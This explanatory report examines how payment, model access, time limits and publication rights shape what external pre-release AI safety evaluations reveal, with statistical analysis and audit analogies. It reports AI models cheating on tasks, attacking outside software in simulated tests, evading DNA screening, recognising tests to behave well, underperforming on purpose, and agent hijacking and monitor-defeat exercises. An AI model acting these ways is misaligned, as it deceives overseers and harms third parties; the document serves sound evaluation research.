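# How payment, access, time and publication rights affect what external AI safety tests show before release

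## What external testing before release involves

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before releasing them to the public. Since 2023, some of these companies have also let outside organisations, called external evaluators (or "third-party evaluators" or "assessors"), run their own tests. This work counts as pre-release evaluation if it happens before the public gets the model, even though the developer's staff may already have been using it for weeks. Evaluators look for abilities that could do large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and for behaviour the developer did not want, such as lying about whether a job is finished. The developer usually reports some of the findings in a system card, a document describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards at release.

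The argument for outside testing is that a company checking its own work may see what it hopes to see. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes outside assessment as a protection against "self-confirmation". The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of large developers, adds that outsiders can bring independent methods and expertise. No law requires a developer to invite them, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, so the developer and the evaluator agree on the terms themselves. These terms differ a lot from one test to the next. They cover who pays, what the evaluator can examine, how long it has, what it may publish and sometimes what the developer will do with the results.

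### The evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, mostly measures how much difficult work a model can do on its own. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive or sabotage the people they work for. SecureBio, also a nonprofit, covers biological weapons and related risks. Transluce, a research nonprofit, has the job of finding what OpenAI's own alignment tests miss, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Alignment tests check whether a model acts as its developers intend. Goodfire studies the computations inside a model rather than its answers. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, works with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

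The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, are government bodies that do similar work under voluntary agreements. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer, but found an important flaw only in tests after release. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), the CAISI team found two security holes and at first thought attackers could not use them. The team then combined them with a method for hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time.

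### One evaluation, from the choice of evaluator to release

SecureBio's test of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, shows the usual order of events.

OpenAI first had to choose an evaluator, which raised the question of payment. Developers choose who examines them, which experts regard as a threat to independence, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Under its published practices for all assessments, SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, takes no money for other engagements, and refuses any funding that depends on the result.

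The developer and the tester then agree on terms. For Astra, they agreed on five business days. They also settle publication rights at this stage, before there is anything to publish. These rights take two main forms. An approval right lets the developer stop a text or finding from being published, while a redaction right lets it remove only specified confidential information. SecureBio allows redaction of business secrets but not of unfavourable findings, whereas OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR (2026) published about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

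The evaluator then receives the model. Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and the public gets the final one. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), SecureBio had a pre-release checkpoint, two configurations with safeguards, and a "railfree" or helpful-only version, meaning one without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. For the capability tests, OpenAI also turned off its classifiers, the separate programs that block dangerous exchanges.

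What a test shows depends heavily on which version of the model the evaluator gets. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a task in which a model must design DNA sequences that evade the screening software of companies that make DNA to order. The launch candidate refused. The helpful-only version found a method that evaded one commercial screening program on the large majority of attempts, though a criminal would find the method inconvenient to use. An evaluator with access to only the launch candidate would have seen the refusal and not learned whether the model could do the task.

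Access also varies in depth. With black-box access, evaluators see only the model's outputs. Grey-box access adds some of its internal values, and white-box access lets evaluators see and alter the whole model. Developers decide separately whether to share the raw chain of thought, which is the unedited reasoning a model writes before its answer. Ordinary users usually cannot see it.

Evaluators run short of time during testing. Much of their effort goes into elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do through better prompts, software tools, repeated attempts or further training. If they stop too soon, they risk a false negative, a result that misses a dangerous ability or tendency the model has. SecureBio cut back the scope of its Astra assessment and then, according to its own disclosure reported by NPR, received four business days instead of the agreed five.

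SecureBio still found that Astra correctly answered 57.8% of the questions it did not refuse on a test of practical laboratory virology, the highest score SecureBio had seen. Astra's helpful-only version also produced the first response to earn full marks on the DNA-screening task, although SecureBio's experts doubted how well that response would work in practice.

After testing, the evaluator writes a report and shows it to the developer, and the publication terms take effect. Some of the findings then go into the system card. For Astra, OpenAI condensed SecureBio's work into four paragraphs that give the scores and configurations but not how many days SecureBio had for testing, which readers have to get from SecureBio.

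The developer then releases the model or holds it back. OpenAI and some other companies have set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will add protections or hold the model back. After testing that included work by an outside firm, Irregular, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It strengthened its safeguards and released the model. Outside evidence can inform such a decision, but the company makes it. An outside result can change the decision only if it arrives while there is still time to fix something or delay the release, and if the people deciding are willing to do so.

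### What makes a result interpretable

A test result is interpretable when a reader can tell which conclusions it supports and which it does not. (Goodfire's field, the study of model internals, goes by the name "interpretability", which is a different matter.)

SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, describes one such test. SecureBio had access to two checkpoints from 2 to 9 April, and three of its scientists spent about 22 hours questioning them by hand. On a set of harmful and harmless biology prompts, GPT-5.5 refused fewer of the harmful ones than its predecessor, GPT-5.4. But the GPT-5.4 figure included the blocking classifiers, which OpenAI had switched off for the GPT-5.5 test, so SecureBio drew no conclusion about how well the released product would refuse. SecureBio also hadn't systematically tried to jailbreak the model (trick it out of its refusals),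 and said it was therefore unsure whether the safeguards would stop a determined user.

Without those details, a reader could have mistaken the same numbers for proof that GPT-5.5 was less safe. Someone who saw only the refusals in conversation could have concluded, also without sufficient evidence, that it was safe enough.

### Abilities, behaviour and arguments

"Outside experts tested the model" can refer to three quite different jobs, and people often confuse them.

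One kind of external test measures what a model can do, as in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives models software tasks of varying length and estimates a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. For Sol, the estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted the model's cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. When METR excluded attempts with cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these estimates robust. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-run trend in AI abilities.

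Behavioural tests are used to find out whether a model will do something like break into a system when nobody told it to, whereas ability tests show only whether it can. For Astra, UK AISI simulated hard cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In some runs Astra attacked outsiders' software, including by trying to plant malicious code in open-source projects. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Every system involved was simulated. Astra often considered that possibility in its reasoning, and UK AISI could not say how far this had influenced its actions. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness, and it may change how the model behaves.

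A single success at a dangerous task shows that a model has the ability, but 500 well-behaved runs in a test of behavior show only how the model acted in those settings. A slightly different instruction might have produced different behavior. A model's behavior can also interfere with tests of its ability. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol's habit of cheating made the measurement of its skill unreliable.

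The remaining job is to review a safety case, the developer's argument that the risk from a model is low. The evaluator mostly examines the reasoning and the evidence behind it, some of which may be confidential. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the work of its users or developers. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", though it disputed several steps in the argument. In another report, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. METR (2026) found in its original review that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR was assessing the argument, so the risk could still be very low.

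### From 2023 to 2026

METR began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center. Beth Barnes started it in 2022 after leaving OpenAI, partly because she thought a neutral organisation should develop such tests. In the first half of 2023, ARC Evals tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before release, and some people took this to mean that an independent auditor had checked the models.

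METR later rejected that description of the best-known early example of outside testing. It called the work informal pilots, done under a confidentiality agreement that gave it no right to share its findings outside the companies. There was no formal expectation that the findings would inform release, and METR said it had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. OpenAI had acknowledged some of the access limits in its GPT-4 system card. The testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks), and they never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and solve problems better than the versions they saw.

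External testing grew slowly until the summer of 2024. In March, TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* described METR, then with 20 employees, as the only safety-testing organisation to have partnered with leading AI companies. Google let a small set of outside groups examine a February 2024 checkpoint of its Gemini 1.5 Pro model, with black-box access and the option of turning the safety filters off. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the US institute in August 2024. In November, the US and UK institutes published their first joint evaluation, of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

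METR's record gives a rough measure of the growth. The list in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* has no entries between March 2023 and August 2024, then shows three evaluations in partnership with developers in 2024, six in 2025 and two in 2026. The 2026 figure somewhat understates METR's work that year. METR's *Updates* also records four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and three-week attempts to defeat the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

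The field had a few dozen organisations worldwide by that autumn, according to an estimate Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom gave NPR. Anthropic and OpenAI had also begun to take on embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access to its internal systems, records or staff. Anthropic announced its first such partnership, with Accenture, in September. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the terms but judged them weaker than what the company's chief executive had promised.

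## How test conditions change what a clean result shows

When two evaluators both report finding nothing dangerous, one report can be much stronger evidence of safety than the other because the terms of their tests differed. A simple probability calculation shows how large the difference can be.

### From the model to the public record

Four things have to happen before the public learns of a danger in a model. The model must have it, testing must elicit it, someone must recognise it in the results, and someone must report it. The overall probability is a product:

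P(danger reaches the record) = P(present) × P(elicited, if present) × P(recognised, if elicited) × P(reported, if recognised)

Small losses at each stage of testing compound. If testers elicited 80% of the dangers present, recognised 80% of those and reported 80% of what they recognised, the public would learn of only about half of the dangers.

Access and time mostly affect elicitation. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or re-run failed ones. Elicitation failed in SecureBio's DNA-screening task, where GPT-5.6 Sol's refusal hid its ability.

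Whether evaluators recognise a danger depends on what they can see and whether they have time to read it. A refusal or a formatting error can look like inability in an average score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, therefore advises evaluators to read transcripts. Many evaluators also use an AI model to grade answers. If the grader misses harmful answers, the danger goes unrecognised even though the test elicited it. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) says that running statistics directly on uncorrected grades from AI models is normal practice but far too risky.

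Publication rights determine what an evaluator can report. How the evaluator is chosen and paid could weaken any step of the evaluation, including reporting, for instance if a developer picks one who uses unsuitable methods or is reluctant to publish bad news.

### What a clean report is worth

The likelihood ratio of a clean report is the chance that a dangerous model gets one, divided by the chance that a safe model gets one. A ratio of 1 means the report is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 means it is strong evidence of safety. Readers multiply their earlier odds of danger by this ratio to get their new odds.

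In an example with invented numbers, a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before testing, or odds of 1 to 9. Testing misses the danger in half of dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 5% of safe ones, so the other 95% of safe models get a clean report. The likelihood ratio for a clean report is therefore 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53, which lowers the chance of danger from 10% to about 5.5%.

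Suppose the developer also removes 40% of the dangers found from the report without a trace. Out of 100 dangerous models, testing misses 50 and the developer hides the findings on another 20, so 70 get clean reports. A clean report then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only to about 7.6%. If testing misses one danger in ten and the developer removes nothing, a clean report lowers that chance to about 1.2%.

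| Dangers that testing misses | Found dangers that the developer removes | Clean reports per 100 dangerous models | Likelihood ratio | Chance of danger after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 50 | 0.53 | 5.5% |
| 50% | 40% | 70 | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| 10% | none | 10 | 0.11 | 1.2% |
| 10% | 40% | 46 | 0.48 | 5.1% |
| none | 40% | 40 | 0.42 | 4.5% |

With 40% removal, readers learn little more from a very good test than from a mediocre one published in full. Even a perfect test can't get the figure below 4.5%, so past some point better access or more time hardly helps readers unless the publication terms improve too. This all assumes that readers can't see that anything was removed, because a report with a visibly missing passage isn't clean.

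Real miss rates are hard to find. To measure one, an evaluator must test a positive control, a model already known to have the danger the test looks for, and count how often the test catches it. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the catch rate, and without that rate nobody can properly weigh a clean result.

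*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) gives catch rates for a method of spotting models that underperform on purpose. The method flags a model whose pattern of answers is unusual compared with those of 171 genuine models, and its threshold is set to wrongly flag 10% of the genuine ones. In one set of trials, it caught 10 of 11 runs with targeted underperformance but only 2 of 11 with uniform underperformance. For someone who starts with a 10% suspicion of underperformance, a result with no flag would lower that suspicion to about 1% if the underperformance were targeted and about 9% if it were uniform. Eleven runs is a small sample, but the gap is wide, and a reader told only that "the check found nothing" could not tell which figure applied.

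A useful test must also succeed much less often against acceptable models than against dangerous ones. Kaur imagines an expert attack that draws harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If that attack fails once, the likelihood ratio is 0.11, as good as the best testing in the table without removal. An attack that works on 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones gives a ratio of only 0.67 when it fails, because it is nearly as likely to succeed on an acceptable model as on a dangerous one.

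### When nobody publishes anything

A missing report is harder to interpret than a clean one because its meaning depends on how likely it is that a test took place. Suppose a developer publishes only clean results, and testing misses one danger in ten. If outsiders know that a test took place, the lack of a report should raise their estimate of the chance of danger from 10% to 67%, using the numbers above. If they think there is only a 30% chance that anyone ran a test, it should raise their estimate to just 13%.

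*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises the general theory, which economists worked out decades ago. If disclosure costs nothing and everyone knows that a seller is informed, buyers assume the worst of a seller who stays silent, so every seller except the worst discloses. This no longer holds when disclosure is costly or the seller may have no information. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes Ronald Dye's 1985 model, in which someone with bad evidence can pretend to have none and nobody can prove otherwise.

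An AI developer is in that position whenever it can keep the existence of a test confidential. Announcing that a named evaluator has started work, before there are any results, would remove the excuse that no test took place. This would help even if the evaluator had no right to publish its findings, though outsiders would still have to allow for innocent reasons for silence, such as the cost of preparing a report.

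### How many clean runs are enough

So far we have treated the miss rate as a single number. Part of it comes from luck, because a model that misbehaves only occasionally may not do so during the test.

If a model fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%. For more than about 30 runs, the bound is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. Sixty clean runs still allow a failure rate of about 5%, because a model with that rate would pass all 60 about one time in 20.

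Drug researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers who read "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they checked for adverse effects.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the standard formula gives an error bar of zero width when a model never fails, as if the true failure rate were certainly zero. For small tests they recommend other intervals, including a Bayesian one that would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 4.8% after 60 clean runs.

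The number of test prompts needed depends on how rare the harm is. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. By Kaur's calculation, a model that responds harmfully 1% of the time would have only a 0.5% chance of giving no harmful responses on AdvBench, so a clean result is strong evidence against a harm that common. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance of a clean result rises to 59%. Keeping the chance of missing a harm under 5% takes 299 prompts if the harm occurs in 1% of responses, 2,995 if it occurs in 0.1%, and about 300,000 if it occurs once in 100,000. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are adequate for frequent harms but fall far short for rare catastrophic ones, which seems right as far as the number of prompts is concerned.

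Public use gives a model many more chances to fail than testing does. Test sets contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while released models handle billions a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measured how likely each test query was to produce a harmful output, even when it produced none, and then extrapolated from the ten riskiest queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Most of their experiments needed the probabilities that the model assigned to its outputs, which evaluators with black-box access don't get. Evaluators with better access can therefore partly make up for a small number of runs.

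### When the runs are fewer than they look

The rule of three requires independent runs, but test prompts often come in families of near-copies. If each family has 25 prompts and results within a family have a modest correlation of 0.1, the standard correction divides the sample size by 3.4. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then provide about as much information as 153 independent prompts.

Expert testing by hand shrinks even more. Kaur counts a campaign of a hundred probes, each building on the last, as one trial. On that reckoning, the 22 hours that three SecureBio scientists spent questioning GPT-5.5 amount to a few trials, however many messages they typed. (A few trials by skilled people can still be worth more than thousands of canned prompts, as with the expert attack above.)

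Asking a model the same question only a few times can also miss failures. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed no failure in three attempts, but three clean attempts are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%.

Published reports rarely let readers make these corrections. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five responses to each prompt. Kaur found no way to recover the rate per response, which is the rate that matters to users. Across nine such documents, Kaur found only one result with both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact total, and none with the information needed to correct for related prompts.

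A test also covers only the questions in it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* shows that the second is more uncertain. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population.

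### When the model behaves differently under test

All the bounds above apply to the failure rate under test. They carry over to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Kaur proves that a clean test puts no upper limit on the real failure rate in the extreme case where the harm occurs only in situations that the test almost never includes and real use almost always does.

A model's failure rate in tests can differ from its rate in real use even if the model can't recognise a test, because testers and ordinary users ask different things. The gap can be larger if the model does recognise tests. For example, a model might misbehave in 5% of real uses but recognise nine tests in ten and behave well in those. Its failure rate in tests would be 0.5%, so it would have a 74% chance of completing 60 runs without a failure, compared with about 5% if it couldn't recognise tests. Adding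 runs would only narrow the estimate around 0.5%, well below the 5% rate in real use.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) treats testing as a game in which the evaluator tests one copy of an AI and then decides whether to release another. In a well-designed test, the AI is unable to distinguish being tested from being released. Evaluators therefore need to count good results and also have evidence that the test looked real to the AI.

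### False alarms

A false positive is a result that reports a danger the model doesn't have. In the illustration, 5% of safe models get one. If testing catches half of real dangers and the developer removes nothing, a report of danger raises the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 53%. Nearly half of such reports would be wrong, because safe models outnumber dangerous ones nine to one and even a low false-positive rate produces many false reports.

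Models can produce false positives by exploiting loopholes, for example by finding the solution file in the test environment. METR ran into this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. The test may also be easier than the real task. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) relays researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that can't answer biology questions is probably no help to a weapon maker, but one that can answer them isn't necessarily able to help a novice build a weapon. Wrong answers are reassuring only if the elicitation was good, because a model that refused the questions or had poor tools would also get them wrong.

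If evaluators raise the threshold at which they call a result dangerous, they give fewer false alarms but miss more real dangers. More time and information can reduce both errors, according to Charnock and colleagues, because evaluators can repeat a surprising result and find its cause. A developer worried about false alarms therefore has its own reason to allow a longer test.

### "No evidence" and "evidence of absence"

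An evaluator who ran no tests could truthfully write "we found no evidence that the model is dangerous". A test result is evidence that the model is not dangerous only if a dangerous model would have been unlikely to produce it.

In *Saying 'no' with confidence*, a guide for biologists, Halsey (2025) explains that an ordinary significance test can provide evidence against "no effect" but never for it. One alternative is an equivalence test, in which researchers decide what size of effect would matter and then check whether the data rule it out. An AI evaluator could similarly name a tolerable failure rate in advance. If that rate is 1%, 60 runs without a failure don't rule out a higher rate, but 300 do, provided the runs are independent and the model behaves as it would in real use.

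Likelihood ratios are another option. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* uses a rough scale for them, calling them Bayes factors. A value near 1 counts as absence of evidence, and a value below one third counts as evidence of absence. By that convention, a clean result from the test that misses half of all dangers (0.53) isn't evidence of absence, but one from the test that misses a tenth (0.11) is, as long as nobody removes findings.

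The evidence needed for a release depends on how bad a mistake would be. Under Kaur's decision rule, someone who thinks releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay should release only if the odds of danger are at most 1 to 100. After a clean report from the best test in the table, the odds are about 1 to 85, which is still too high.

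## Who pays and chooses the evaluator

A test's miss rate, which the earlier examples took as given, varies from one evaluator to the next, and the developer usually picks the evaluator. Suppose three honest evaluators offer to test a model, and their tests would miss 10%, 30% and 50% of dangers. A reader who doesn't know how the developer chose might assume the average, 30%. With the same starting figures as before, a clean report would then lower the chance of danger from 10% to about 3.4%. If the developer chose the evaluator least likely to find anything, the one that misses 50%, the correct figure is 5.5%. The error comes entirely from the developer's choice, since all three evaluators would report their findings honestly.

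### How an evaluator can depend on a developer

The most obvious tie between an evaluator and a developer is a fee. An evaluation involves many judgement calls, such as how long to keep trying after a model fails a task, or whether a strange transcript is a warning or a glitch. An evaluator who wants to please a paying client may settle each close call slightly in the client's favour while sincerely believing that each decision is right. The University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017) lists ways a sponsor can sway a study, from the framing of the question to the "spin" in the conclusions, and few of them require anyone to lie. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2024) similarly argue that private evaluations of language models by companies such as Scale AI can be biased even when the companies act in good faith.

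With a flat fee, an evaluator can't earn more by finding fewer problems, but it may still hope for another contract. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that an assessor can come to rely on regular work from one AI company. They add that many assessors are small, so losing one client would hurt them badly.

Evaluators can also be tied to developers by the shares they own. Some people with the skills to test AI models used to work for the developers and may still hold shares they can't yet sell, so a damaging report could cost them money. An organisation can have a similar interest. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress and builds tests of AI ability, invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. Epoch AI explains in *Funders* that gains from these stocks would give it more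 money when its work matters most.

An evaluator who hopes to work for the developer someday, or who has friends there, may also be reluctant to seem difficult. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its evaluation projects had close personal relationships with such staff. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy that assesses safety-critical systems, told NPR that such ties are hard to avoid because people with enough expertise will probably have met during their careers.

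Sometimes the evaluator's employer also sells the developer something other than evaluations, or sells the developer's products. The usual cautionary example is Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. According to Koivula and Tlaie, Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client.

Turning down money removes only some of these ties. An unpaid evaluator still needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and it may also need free computing, since running a large model through thousands of tests is expensive. METR has said that its work with nonpublic models and its free use of companies' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that several developers also gave METR free access for general research,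 even when it wasn't evaluating anything for them. A developer that disliked a report could therefore make much of METR's other work harder by withdrawing this access.

An evaluator that depends on a developer for future invitations may soften its findings even when it means well. It might drop a request for more records, or phrase a criticism gently, because it thinks the public will be worse off if the developer stops inviting it back. It may be right, but readers don't know that it held back, so they can't tell whether a mildly worded finding describes a minor problem or a serious one.

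Evaluators don't need a company's permission to test a model that anyone can download. METR's *Featured Research* lists three evaluations as having had no company involvement, all of Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. Evaluators do need the company's permission to test a closed model before release.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that these arrangements change what auditors report comes from factories in Gujarat, India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial run with the state's pollution regulator. Plants with high pollution potential had to submit an audit every year, and each hired and paid its own auditor. Among plants that reported what they paid, the average was about 24,000 rupees. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common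 type in the study, would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system, and the researchers changed four things for the rest:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
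- Technical staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also re-checked some plants under the old system and found that auditors often under-reported pollution. For particulate matter in boiler smoke, auditors reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the re-checks found 59% above it. Auditors reported 73% of their readings in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

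Under the new system, such false readings fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The plants then cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the comparison group. Part of that difference comes from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to about 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the cuts came mostly from plants far above it, where the regulator's penalties were harshest.

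Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more pollution at plants they were assigned to than at plants that had hired them, so the improvement can't be explained by honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

The trial can't show which of the four changes had the most effect, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. For example, plants could still shop for a lenient auditor from a central pool if auditors weren't randomly assigned, and randomly assigned auditors couldn't afford to take the measurements without adequate pay. Some separate evidence supports paying auditors for accuracy. When the bonuses began, the pollution that auditors reported at the reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others, although nobody randomised the timing. False reporting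 continued even with all four changes, as 39% of the particulate readings at reformed plants were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks at those plants.

### Sponsored drug trials

Medicine has far more data on sponsorship, but they are less conclusive. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by a network that assesses medical evidence, drew on 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on whether the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). At the first ratio, if 60% of independent studies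 found that a product worked, about 76% of sponsored studies would.

Cochrane found no difference between the sponsored studies and the others in several standard signs of bias, such as how researchers allocated patients to treatments. The sponsored studies were more often properly blinded, meaning that the people involved didn't know who was getting which treatment, but their conclusions agreed with their own results less often. Cochrane concluded that the usual checklists don't capture whatever bias sponsorship introduces. A reader who judges an AI evaluation only by its published methods could miss a similar bias.

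But nobody assigned the sponsors at random. Companies may mostly pay for trials of products they already expect to work, which would produce some of the gap without any distortion. Cochrane rated the quality of its evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

Its figures on harms are the closest match for AI safety testing, which also looks for harm, but they are the least informative, with usable data from only four papers. The ratio was 1.37, with an interval from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsorship could have had a large effect in either direction or none.

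Adding some outside money may reduce the sponsor's influence on results. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the 303 trials with only industry funding, and in 80% of the 106 trials that also had other funding. But outside funders may be drawn to questions whose answers are less certain, which could also explain the difference.

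### What carries over to AI

AI developers, like the Gujarat plants, usually choose their examiners and often pay them. In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported differently under different terms, and this is the result most likely to carry over to AI. If it does, readers need to know the terms an evaluator worked under, as well as whether it is competent and well-meaning.

The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to AI testing. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply even to environmental rules in other countries. Gujarat's auditors were inventing readings for a regulator that barely looked at them. AI evaluators often publish under their own names, and some started this work because they were worried about AI. Their bias is more likely to affect how hard they look for problems and how they word their findings than to lead them to make up numbers, so it is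 also harder to catch.

The re-checks would also be harder to copy. An engineer can return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant against the same legal limit, but there is no agreed measure of how dangerous an AI model is. Two competent evaluators may disagree because one was better at getting the model to show what it can do. A second evaluator could still repeat a random sample of the first one's tests if the developer kept the same checkpoint and settings available.

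The regulator in Gujarat could also have a plant's electricity cut off, and the law required the plants to have an audit. An AI developer, by contrast, can refuse an evaluator it didn't choose.

### How AI evaluators get their money

METR doesn't accept compensation for its risk assessments, including its September 2026 test of Claude Opus 5.5. Its funding comes from donors, including The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street. Its *Why donate?* says METR can't take donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Barnes had earlier described a looser rule, under which METR was open to gifts from individual employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

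METR raised roughly $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, which makes it easier for the group to turn down work on bad terms. But donors can have interests too. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, is among those who doubt that METR is independent, given its links to people who work for Anthropic or have invested in the company.

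METR criticised Anthropic's argument in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which shows that dependence on access doesn't always silence an evaluator. But the review can't show how often METR held back, and a developer can accept some criticism more easily than a finding that would delay a release.

At the other end of the range, Anthropic pays Faculty directly for its evaluation work. Anthropic and Accenture, which owns Faculty, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic said that the work was too urgent to wait for another arrangement but that funding should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". Accenture has a separate deal to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. NPR found that the two companies' press releases about the evaluation partnership did not acknowledge the possible conflict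 of interest.

More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on the day of the Accenture announcement. They asked that embedded evaluators not belong to or answer to frontier AI companies. They also asked that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with those companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Evaluators could still charge ordinary fees under these conditions. Accenture seems to fail the condition on other business because of its sales partnership, unless the partnership is too small to count as significant.

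According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the criteria Anthropic published in October include real independence, with no shares in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. Whether Faculty meets them depends on what counts as dependence. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but the Faculty team that does this work might not survive in its present form. Anthropic expected METR to pay for its embedded work from its own funding, so METR meets the financial part more easily, but it still needs Anthropic's systems to do the work.

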